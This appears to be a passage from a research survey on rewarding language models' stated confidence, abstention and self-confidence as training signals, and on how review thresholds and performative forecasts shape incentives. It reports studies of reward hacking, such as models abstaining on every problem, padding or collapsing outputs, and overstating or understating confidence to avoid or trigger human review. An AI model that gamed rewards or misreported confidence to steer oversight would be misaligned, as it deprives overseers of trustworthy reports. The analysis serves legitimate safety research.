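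The doubled Brier penalty makes giving up worthwhile below 50% confidence, as does a rubric that deducts one point per error. In the experiments, the models mostly gave up openly, and "Unknown, 0%" doesn't mislead anyone. A developer who wants a model to stay silent below 50% might be satisfied with that. It counts as gaming here because the developer wanted the model's best attempt with an honest confidence, such as 30%, and set an abstention threshold by accident when choosing the penalty weight.

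### When "I am unsure" becomes a shortcut

Giving a model credit for abstaining creates a loophole if the model is still learning to solve the problems. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed credit of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for expressing uncertainty. On mathematics, Qwen 3 8B almost never expressed uncertainty, while Llama 3.1 8B ended up expressing it on every problem when the credit was 0.5 or more.

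The second outcome follows from the threshold rule, although Zeng and colleagues call it reward hacking. Before this training, Llama solved about 19% of the test problems. If the training problems were similarly hard, an attempt earned about 0.2 on average, while "unsure" earned at least 0.5. This is harmful because a model that stops trying produces no correct solutions to learn from.

They think Qwen almost never expresses doubt because GRPO compares each response with its group's average. If six responses are right, one is wrong and one is unsure with a credit of 0.5, the average is 0.81, so training discourages both the unsure response and the wrong one. They think this suppresses honest doubt, although with six of the seven attempts right, attempting an answer really is the better choice.

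Their method, UCPO, compares right and wrong answers only with each other. An unsure response gets the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

γ = (1 − P_u) × P_w / (P_u + P_w) − P_u × P_r / (P_r + P_w),

where P_r, P_w and P_u are the shares of right, wrong and unsure responses in the group. With two right, four wrong and two unsure responses, γ is 0.42, so training encourages doubt. With one right, one wrong and six unsure, γ is −0.34, and training discourages it. The shortcut stops paying once too many responses take it.

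This prevents the collapse, but it gives the developer no threshold to set. If the share of the model's attempts that are right stayed fixed at one fifth, γ would reach zero when 62% of responses were unsure. At four fifths, it would reach zero when 29% were unsure. The model would express doubt more often on harder questions, but still fairly often on questions it usually gets right. UCPO also skips any group without both a right and a wrong answer, so the model learns nothing from questions it never gets right, where admitting doubt would be most useful.

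On mathematics, compared with ordinary GRPO, UCPO raised the share of definite answers that were right from 20.1% to 28.5% for Llama and from 75.6% to 79.6% for Qwen. It also slightly improved the F1 score, which penalises unnecessary abstention as well as errors. On multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science, definite answers were also right more often, but F1 fell from 73.0 to 70.8 for Qwen and from 49.3 to 43.1 for Llama. On these tests, the models seem to have abstained on too many questions they could have answered.

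### Frontier models under a stated penalty

The training experiments in this section all used models with at most 9 billion parameters. Larger models could behave differently in either direction. They get more questions right, so their chance of being right falls below a break-even point such as 50% on fewer questions, but they may also recognise those questions more accurately.

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from 2025 without retraining them: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA and stated the credit for abstaining in each prompt. The models abstained more often when the credit was higher, but not often enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by never answering. At the 75% threshold, this means that more than a quarter of the answers each model gave were wrong.

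Models are usually ranked by accuracy, which doesn't expose this. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors by abstaining. Under OpenAI's own guidance, no answer is better than a wrong one, but the two count the same toward accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring, the models scored higher with the remedy at every penalty, including zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

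## Using a model's confidence as its reward

The rewards in the last section compare the model's stated confidence with whether its answer is correct, so the developer needs an answer key. Some training methods don't need an answer key because they reward the model just for being confident. The developer calculates this confidence, which the model doesn't state, from the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), or from how often its answers to the same question agree.

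A reward based on the model's confidence doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so it isn't a proper score, and the model gets the highest reward by being certain of everything. Developers use it anyway because answer keys are expensive and may not exist for new problems. *DE-Venus* (2026), a training framework for language models, offers several of these rewards as options but warns that an overconfident model may reinforce its own errors.

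### Six measures of confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, reward a measure called self-certainty. It is the average, over all the tokens in a response, of

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σ log(V × p_j),

where V is the size of the vocabulary, p_j is the probability of token j, and U is the uniform distribution. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08. Other methods use other measures:

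| Reward | Score for one response |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Average distance of the next-token probabilities from uniform |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy (spread) of the next-token probabilities |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log probability of the tokens the model wrote |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote |
| Probability disparity | Average gap between the two likeliest tokens |
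| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the commonest among the model's samples, otherwise 0 |

### Why confidence helps at first

A reasonably good starting model is right more often when it is confident, so rewarding confidence favours right answers on average. Zhao and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 7,500 mathematics problems with self-certainty as the only reward. Its accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% it reached when trained with an answer key. On programming problems, its accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the mathematics answer key lowered it to 8.5%. Random rewards severely damaged the same model, so its confidence did carry information about which answers were right.

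Some of the gain may come from more coherent output. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version often wrote repetitive nonsense in the chat format and scored 9.0% on MATH500. Training on self-certainty raised its score to 53.0%.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what the majority-vote reward does to a single question. Suppose the commonest answer has a share p of the model's responses, and training penalises moving away from the current model with a coefficient β. The policy with the highest reward then gives that answer with probability

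p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is right. With β = 1, a share of 40% grows to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, although a real update covers only part of each step. If the most common answer is right, accuracy on the question rises from 40% to 93%. If it is wrong and the right answer started at 30%, accuracy falls to about 3%.

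He and colleagues call this sharpening and extend the analysis to the other rewards. To test it, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model separately on each of 25 problems, with a reward based on trajectory-level entropy. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. In the other three, the preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

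Taking more samples makes a majority vote match the model's most likely answer more reliably, even when that answer is wrong, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. A vote among 5 samples picks the wrong answer 68% of the time, and a vote among 65 picks it about 95% of the time.

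A model's average accuracy can rise even as it gets worse at many individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through majority-vote training. Across two sets of mathematics problems, the three models they tested newly learned 0.7% of the problems and got worse at 21.6%. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 improved from 43.9% to 52.1% on MATH-500 because it became more consistent on problems it could already solve, even though it lost accuracy on more than half of the problems. The stronger Qwen 3 4B got worse at only 0.8% of the problems.

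### Fixed scorers and moving scorers

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a policy could exploit self-certainty. In one run, a frozen copy of the starting model computed the reward. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so extra text that the frozen copy found easy to predict would raise it. In the other run, the policy scored itself, so the scorer changed during training, and Zhao and colleagues saw no hacking.

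The second result offers only limited reassurance, because one pass through the training problems takes only about 59 updates at the usual batch size. When the method was first applied to larger models, training collapsed at the very start. The 7-billion-parameter model solved the given problem and then went straight on to an unrelated one, increasingly often as training continued. Similar behaviour had appeared with the frozen scorer. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more samples per problem prevented the collapse.

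Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained for longer with a reward that changed along with the policy, and saw a clear collapse in accuracy. They rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for agreeing with the majority of its own 32 answers to each question. On DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, accuracy on separate tests at first rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the level that training with true answers eventually reached. Accuracy then collapsed as agreement rose sharply, and the model began to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. This behavior gets the maximum reward because identical answers always agree.

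Shafayat and colleagues prevented the collapse by freezing the labels. They recorded the starting model's majority answers once and trained against those. Training was stable, and the model did about as well as it had with labels that changed during training.

A frozen standard failed for Zhao and colleagues but worked for Shafayat and colleagues, probably because of what each policy could influence. A frozen scorer grades any text, so the policy can search for text that the scorer overrates. With a frozen label, the policy earns the reward only by giving one specific answer to each question, so repeating the same answer everywhere would fail on most questions. However, a wrong label stays wrong throughout training.

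### How each measure fails

He et al. trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on DAPO with five of the rewards, tuning each separately. Performance rose and then fell in nearly every setting they tried. Majority-vote training collapsed after about 1,000 updates, even when they combined all the settings that had made it more stable.

The probability reward led to very short answers. It multiplies together the probabilities of all the tokens, each below 1, so every added token lowers the reward. A 10-token answer with 90% confidence in each token scores 0.35, while a 200-token answer with 99% confidence in each token scores 0.13.

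Both entropy rewards led to repetition, because the model can improve an average by adding text it gives high probability. If 100 tokens have an average log probability of −0.5, adding 100 repeated tokens at −0.01 raises the average to −0.255. In an extreme case, Zhao and colleagues saw a small model trained on token-level entropy end up writing the same character whatever the question.

Self-certainty and the majority vote declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. He et al. suggest that the vote lasts longer because it depends only on the final answer, so manipulating individual tokens does not increase the reward.

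How a measure fails also depends on the task and the starting model. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to write programs, using self-certainty, both entropy rewards and probability disparity. They left out the majority vote because two correct programs can look different. Responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 updates, even though all four rewards average over tokens and so might be expected to encourage padding. With real tests as the reward, responses stayed at about 5,300 tokens.

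The starting model probably explains the difference. It had already learned to reason at length, and the words a model uses to change course or reconsider are hard to predict, so dropping them raises its average confidence. Jin and colleagues did find that words associated with reasoning became much rarer. With token-level entropy as the reward, accuracy on new programming problems peaked at 16.6% after 30 updates, slightly above the 15.4% reached after 100 updates using real tests. With self-certainty, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by update 200.

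### What self-training does to confidence

Confidence can rise even without a reward for it. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 answer 3,000 trivia questions and trained it on its own answers, over five rounds. They measured its confidence on 600 separate multiple-choice questions. The model was already far too confident, so they first calibrated it and then tracked how far it drifted.

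| | Start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points | about 0 | 4.9 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of questions | 86.7% | 80.0% |

The model's knowledge was about the same as before, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well overall, but that confidence was now too high. Errors among the most confident fifth of its answers also rose from 13% to 20%, which matters to a developer who accepts only the most confident answers. That fifth contains just 120 questions, though, so the difference is about eight answers.

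Self-training doesn't have to raise confidence. If a model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, exact samples contain A and B in those proportions, and one pass of training on them changes nothing on average. Sumit and colleagues traced the rise in confidence to two common choices. They had trained on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards whichever answer it happened to sample. They had also used top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, so that a token with a probability of 96% is always chosen. When they removed both, the entropy of the model's answers stayed flat over four rounds instead of falling by 60%, although they ran this version only once.

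A confidence reward would sharpen even exact samples, because it favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability. Sumit and colleagues tested a mild form of this by training only on the more confident half of the answers. Confidence then exceeded accuracy by 4.6 points, whereas after training on a random half it was 0.3 points below accuracy. This result also comes from a single run.

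Without using labels, a developer can undo most of a general rise in confidence by dividing the model's raw scores for each option by a constant, called a temperature. Sumit and colleagues chose the temperature that returned the model's average entropy to that of the calibrated starting model. In all but one of the variants they tested, the calibration error came within 0.01 of the error with a temperature fitted on labels. But using one temperature for all answers generally can't correct how they rank by confidence, so it wouldn't restore the reliability of the most confident answers.

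Rewarding confidence directly can damage the ranking more. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the model became more certain of right and wrong programs alike, and its certainty separated them less well than that of a model trained with real tests. But in Zhao and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the model trained on self-certainty separated its right and wrong answers best, probably because training was still in its useful phase.

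### When the method is still useful

Using confidence as a reward is safest on a small, fixed set of problems. Experiments by He and colleagues trained on subsets of DAPO for 600 updates each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model hacked the reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set the model's sampled answers soon all agree, so every response gets the same reward and training has nothing left to reinforce. A large set keeps supplying new questions on which agreement can still increase.

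This suits test-time training, in which a developer trains a model on the questions it has to answer. It can work even when the majority vote is wrong. He et al. picked 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong and trained a model on them, and its accuracy on other tests still rose. They think the model memorised those few answers without changing much else.

Training on a small set of problems can still reduce accuracy. When Jin and colleagues trained a model on 279 programming problems using self-certainty as the reward, its accuracy on those problems fell from 16% to 10%.

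Training on easier problems also helps. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of the DAPO problems on which the starting model's answers agreed most with each other, a selection that requires no labels. The model improved through three passes over these problems without hacking the reward, and did about as well as one trained with true answers on the full set.

On harder problems, a developer can withhold the reward when the vote is close. Otherwise, GRPO amplifies weak majorities. If a share f of the responses give the most common answer, each of them gets an advantage of √((1 − f) / f), which is 0.5 when 80% agree and 1.7 when only 25% do. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore gives a positive reward only when the votes are sharply concentrated. This removes doubtful labels but not wrong answers that the model gives consistently, and catching those requires outside evidence.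 *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder, and it uses verification to adjust the weight of each vote.

Confidence rewards can also serve as a warm-up before training with real checks. When Jin and colleagues switched from self-certainty to real tests after 50 updates, the model reached 15.1%, about the same as training with tests from the beginning, so the warm-up saved some test-writing but didn't improve the result. Switching after 105 updates gave only 12.0%. Zhao and colleagues did better in mathematics, where one pass with self-certainty and one with true answers gave 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with true answers.

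A run that ends in collapse can help a developer choose a starting model. He et al. counted the updates before the reward's accuracy fell below 1%. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers, and the test used less than a fifth of the computation of that training. Measuring the reward's accuracy requires true answers, although He et al. describe the test as needing no labels.

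### Signs that it is time to stop

The reward can't be used to tell whether a model is improving or collapsing, because it rises in both cases. Entropy is also unreliable. It fell during the useful phase of He and colleagues' training, but it was very high in the text written by the collapsed model in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment.

Accuracy on a small labelled set works best for deciding when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. At that point the model was also close to its best on the other tests.

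The developer should measure the accuracy of the answers, not of the rewards. *TRUER* (2026) describes a "lucky hit" effect that keeps reward accuracy high even when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose three of ten responses agree on a wrong answer, one is right, and six are wrong in different ways. Rewarding the majority answer gives the wrong reward to the first four responses but correctly gives nothing to the other six, so the rewards are 60% accurate.

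Without labels, a developer can watch for abrupt changes in the responses. Response length fell sharply in the code experiments and jumped when Zhao and colleagues' policy began appending solved problems. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, agreement and the distance from the starting model both jumped as accuracy collapsed. The developer can also count how often unrelated questions get the same final answer and measure how much of each response is repetition.

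Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one update to the next, as an earlier warning for majority-vote training. It rises while the votes are split among several answers, then drops as they settle, and accuracy declines only afterwards. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer received about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third.

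The flip rate also drops when the votes settle on right answers, so a drop doesn't prove failure, but it is a reason to check some answers by hand. Lin and colleagues used the flip rate to reduce the reward on contested problems and to skip many updates on problems that had been contested but later settled. For Llama, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

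## Letting stated confidence decide what gets checked

Many systems use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers a person or a stronger model should check. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), on AI systems that prescribe drugs, describes the usual design, in which the system halts and passes a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set threshold. This saves reviewers' time if the confidence is accurate. But the threshold can change the score the model gets for each confidence level it reports, so a scoring rule that used to reward honesty may stop doing so.

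### What a review threshold does to a proper score

Suppose a person reviews every answer with a stated confidence below 80%. The developer trains the model with a reward of one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty. This reward encourages honest confidence reports when it applies to every answer, but here reviewed answers earn nothing. A model that is 70% sure gets 0 if it reports 70%. If it reports 80%, the answer isn't reviewed and the model earns 0.7 − 0.22 = 0.48 on average.

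Overstating confidence raises the expected reward whenever an answer's chance of being right is between 40% and 80%. Training pushes the stated confidence for all these answers to exactly 80%, because a higher figure would only increase the Brier penalty. Reviewers then see only the answers with less than a 40% chance of being right.

Another scoring rule, which applies only the Brier penalty and only to unreviewed answers, leads the model to understate its confidence. A model that is 90% sure loses 0.09 on average by reporting 90%, but nothing by reporting any figure below 80%, because those answers go to review. The model scores better by sending every answer it is less than certain of to review, so reviewers end up checking nearly everything.

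The table compares these rules with two repairs.

| Payment rule | 70% sure, states 70% (reviewed) | 70% sure, states 80% | 90% sure, states 90% | 90% sure, states 70% (reviewed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier penalty; reviewed answers earn 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Brier penalty on unreviewed answers only | 0 | −0.22 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty; reviewed answers earn 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
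| Correctness minus Brier penalty on every answer | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

A reviewed answer earns a credit of 0.64, the same as an honest report of 80%, so the model does best by sending an answer to review exactly when its chance of being right is below 80%. But it gets that credit whether the answer is right or wrong, which removes the incentive to try on hard questions. Every report below 80% also earns the same credit, so the model has no reason to distinguish 70% from 10%.

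Scoring the model's original answer to every question avoids both problems, but the developer has to find out whether the unreviewed answers were right. In a deployed system, the reviewed answers are often the only ones with known outcomes. If the developer applies the Brier penalty to those alone, the model avoids it by reporting 80% or more.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) studies the same setup, in which a system's confidence is scored for calibration and compared with a threshold that determines how much the system may do alone. It describes the result as a conflict between calibration and autonomy. The conflict can also come from the owner's interests. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a software engineer who reads a coding agent's confidence on each feature request and decides whether to delegate the work. If the agent's objective is revenue or engagement, honest reporting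 is not an equilibrium, because the agent can do better by misreporting its confidence.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Review can also change the event the model is forecasting. Suppose the developer scores the final answer, after any correction, and reviewers get 95% of answers right. A model that is 70% sure of its answer then has no accurate report available. If it reports 70%, the answer goes to review and is right 95% of the time. If it reports 95%, nobody reviews the answer and it is right 70% of the time. The lowest Brier penalty comes from a report just under the 80% review threshold. The average penalty is 0.07 for a report of 79% and 0.22 for a report of 80%.

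Oesterheld and colleagues give a general analysis of such forecasts, in which f(p) is the probability of the event after the forecaster reports p. They call a report honest if f(p) = p. They prove that every strictly proper score sometimes favours a dishonest report, even when only one honest report exists and any change in the report changes the event's probability by a smaller amount. Under fairly mild assumptions about how f varies, the report with the best expected score is almost never honest, apart from extreme reports that rule out an outcome.

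One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, which readers consult before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Suppose a forecast of 60% would be accurate, and each extra percentage point raises the real chance of a run by 0.4 points. The honest forecast has an expected Brier penalty of 0.240. A forecast of 80% raises the real chance to 68% and has an expected penalty of 0.232, the lowest possible. The forecaster gets a better expected score by making a run more likely, even though the published figure is 12 points too high.

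Oesterheld and colleagues bound this error for the Brier score. With two outcomes, the gap between the report and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. In the bank example, this bound is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points, which equals the actual gap. In simulations with five outcomes and random linear influences, the average straight-line distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

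If there are only two outcomes and the influence has a known limit, the developer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a different proper score. But that score may penalize a small misreport near one probability exponentially more than the same misreport near another, so a model trained with it could be much less accurate where the penalties are low. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for a given strength of influence.

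An answer is either right or wrong, so confidence is an example of the easier, two-outcome case. But a hard review threshold violates the other condition, because moving the report from 79% to 80% abruptly changes whether the answer gets reviewed. A developer could restore a limit by gradually lowering the chance of review as confidence rises.

Training on past outcomes can remove the incentive to influence them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each new forecast is fitted to the outcomes the previous forecast produced, the forecasts converge on an honest report under suitable conditions. In the bank example, they would go from 80% to 68%, 63%, 61% and eventually 60%. With the hard review threshold, however, stated confidence would alternate between 95% and 70% forever if the model were retrained on corrected answers.

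Reinforcement learning on live outcomes lacks this protection because it strengthens any report that scores well, including one that does so by changing the outcome.

### Audits, competing forecasters and conditional forecasts

An audit adds a penalty for misreporting. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) assumes that the expected penalty grows with the gap between the report and the honest probability. For the bank forecast, an expected penalty equal to the squared gap moves the best report from 80% to about 63%. Quadrupling that penalty moves it to 61%. The best report never becomes fully honest, because the proper score still rewards influencing the outcome. Replacing the proper score with a fixed reward makes honesty optimal, since only the audit penalty then depends on the report.

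Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to penalise an algorithm for misreporting. The audit also has to recognise a misreport, which can be hard because an inaccurate forecast can look as plausible as an accurate one.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes the gain from influencing the decision by making forecasters compete. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of its rivals. In the earlier example of two marketing campaigns, with a 60% chance of success for A and 10% for B, a lone expert gained by lowering A's forecast to 5%, so that the company ran the more predictable B. If there is also an honest rival, and the company believes the more favourable forecast for each campaign, the company still runs A and the misreporting expert ends up 0.30 behind the rival. If the expert instead raises B's forecast to 70%, the company runs B, but the expert ends up 0.36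 behind.

Neither forecaster gains from an easier campaign, because the rival's score improves by the same amount. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum rule can make both the forecasts and the choice reliable. The proof assumes every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

Hudson also trained small networks to forecast the results of eight actions for a simulated user. With an ordinary score, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about all eight actions overall, and the user's results stopped improving. Zero-sum training prevented this and reduced the manipulation in networks that had already learned it. Both forecasts came from copies or variants of one network. Hudson has not tested the method on real-world data.

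A conditional forecast reports a separate probability for each possible response to the forecast. In the review example, the model could state "70% without review, 95% with review", and both figures would stay accurate whatever the reviewer did. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that an accurate conditional forecast exists, provided the forecast affects the outcome only through the response.

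An ordinary score can fail to reward accuracy when the forecast affects what gets checked. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecaster predicts a terrible jam on Route A, where traffic is hard to predict. Drivers switch to the more predictable Route B, so nobody finds out that the forecast for Route A was wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary proper score solves this problem in general.

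One of their solutions removes the noise term, p(1 − p), from the Brier penalty and leaves only the squared gap between the report and the true probability. A developer with n outcomes from the same kind of case, of which a share s were successes, can estimate the squared gap as

(s − report)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1).

If 70 of 100 unreviewed answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right, the squared gap is 0.010, and subtracting 0.002 for sampling noise gives an estimate of 0.008. For honest reports, the estimate averages zero however noisy the cases are. So under the rule that penalises only unreviewed answers, a model that is 90% sure would no longer lose 0.09 by saying so. But it would gain nothing either, because the penalty for a reviewed answer is also zero.

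Another solution, which Boeken and colleagues attribute to Chen and others, uses random checks. If the developer checks 5% of the confident answers and counts each of their scores 20 times, the score is the same on average as if the developer had checked them all. The drawback is noise, since the model would lose 16.2 points for one wrong answer at 90% confidence if the developer checked it.

Boeken and colleagues also consider rewarding the forecaster according to the user's result. Suppose a correct final answer is worth one point, reviewers are always right, and a review subtracts 0.2 points. A reviewed answer is worth 0.8 points, so the model scores highest by requesting review when its confidence is below 80%, which is also what the user would want. They prove that adding a small proper score can make the report itself accurate if the user's options always differ in value by some minimum.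 The guarantee fails near the 80% threshold, where the options are almost equal in value.

### When review also trains the model

Reviewers' corrections often become training data. If the model's confidence determines which answers a person reviews, it also determines which corrections the model later learns from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to aim for while already being rewarded for it.

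A process for learning a reward function is riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function the agent learns. In an uninfluenceable process, the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not alter.

In their example, a child adopts whichever career the first parent they ask recommends. Becoming a banker earns 10 points and becoming a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother also subtracts a point under either career. The child still asks her and gets 9 points, even though the question teaches the child nothing. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals their shared recommendation, and the process is uninfluenceable.

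A process can keep the average fixed and still allow manipulation. For example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can swap its goal from winning to losing before the flip. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, but the agent makes the swap anyway because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a small grid. When both parents would say "doctor", the riggable agent never asked either of them. It remained formally undecided and went for the money, expecting a reward of 4.9 but earning −0.1 under the correct goal. An agent that had to follow what the mother would say, whether or not it asked her, went for the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

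The second agent illustrates their remedy, which is to define the reward by what people would have said under a fixed policy. For a routing system, the closest equivalent is probably to take training corrections from answers sampled at random, regardless of stated confidence. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Their experiments demonstrate the incentive in agents that knew how their questions would affect their goals, but they aren't evidence about language models.

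### Whether confidence drives what models do

Language models have confidence signals that affect their decisions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its earlier confidence, taken from the probabilities of its answers, predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

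To test cause and effect, researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B by adding or subtracting the average difference in activity between confident and unconfident cases. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the strongest push towards doubt to 7.0% at the strongest push towards confidence. However, the researchers had chosen the cases by the gap between confidence in the best answer and confidence in abstaining, so the adjustment probably also contained some of the tendency to abstain.

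The models could also follow a stated threshold, but how well they did so depended on the wording. With the instructions that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

A confidence signal can affect decisions without improving them. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) paused models near the end of their reasoning and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The models then chose whether to answer or call a tool. Across nine open-weight models and two tasks, tool use was a median of 20.6 percentage points higher after the doubtful sentence than after the confident one. For two larger models, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

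When a confidence statement changed a model's decision, the new decision matched the model's real ability in a median of 42% of cases, only 2 points better than random selection. So a system that feeds these statements back into a model's reasoning can change how much the model delegates without making it delegate the right problems.

### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

Models that asked for help only when it maximised the stated score would stop asking if asking always made them score lower. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven open-weight models and 2,291 questions. A correct answer earned one point, and consulting an expert deducted a fixed amount plus a penalty for waiting. At the highest waiting penalty, even a correct expert answer earned at most −0.5, while a wrong answer without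 help earned 0.

The table compares the models with a rule that uses their measured confidence to maximise the expected score.

| Condition | Rule based on expected score | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help when every request loses points | 0% | 20.8% to 94.1% |
| Change when the waiting cost rises from 0 to 0.1 | down 10.1 to 15.6 points | from down 0.6 to up 14.4 points |
| Change when free expert help rises from 60% to 95% accuracy | up 42.0 to 72.4 points | from down 4.3 to up 5.6 points |

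The models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but the value of that help hardly affected how often they asked. In a wider test of 46 models, at least 16 asked for help on more than half the questions when the cost of help was highest.

The models fail partly because they struggle to turn the numbers into a decision. The seven models picked the better action 58.5% to 69.0% of the time in a purely numerical task that gave them the accuracies and costs. When You and colleagues supplied the expected score of each action, the range rose to 83.4% to 99.7%. But adding such a score table to real questions made the models' answers less accurate.

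Moving the decision outside the model worked better. In a separate task with eight models, You and colleagues kept the answers fixed and let a simple expected-score rule choose between the model's answer and the expert's. The rule gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. A rule that used each model's overall accuracy and ignored its confidence on each question did just as well. The benefit therefore came from weighing the points at stake correctly, and the stated confidence added nothing measurable.

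### Routing errors from poor self-knowledge

Many routing errors can be explained without any incentive to misreport confidence, because the model's confidence doesn't track its mistakes. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four models state their confidence after each step of a mathematics problem. At the first wrong step, their average confidence was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. Stated confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing correct steps from faulty ones.

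Theron then replaced the stated confidence at the wrong step with 10%. The models recovered 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when the figure was 95%. But the same change at a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points, and the models could not tell which steps called for low confidence.

Stated confidence is also much more reliable on some tasks than on others. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), four families of open models stated higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. A correct answer had the higher confidence only 28% to 36% of the time, so reviewing only the answers with low stated confidence would catch fewer fabrications than reviewing the same number at random. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) finds a similar reversal for Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok when they guess an author's age.

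Stated confidence works much better on simple trivia. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 questions. A correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 95% of the time.

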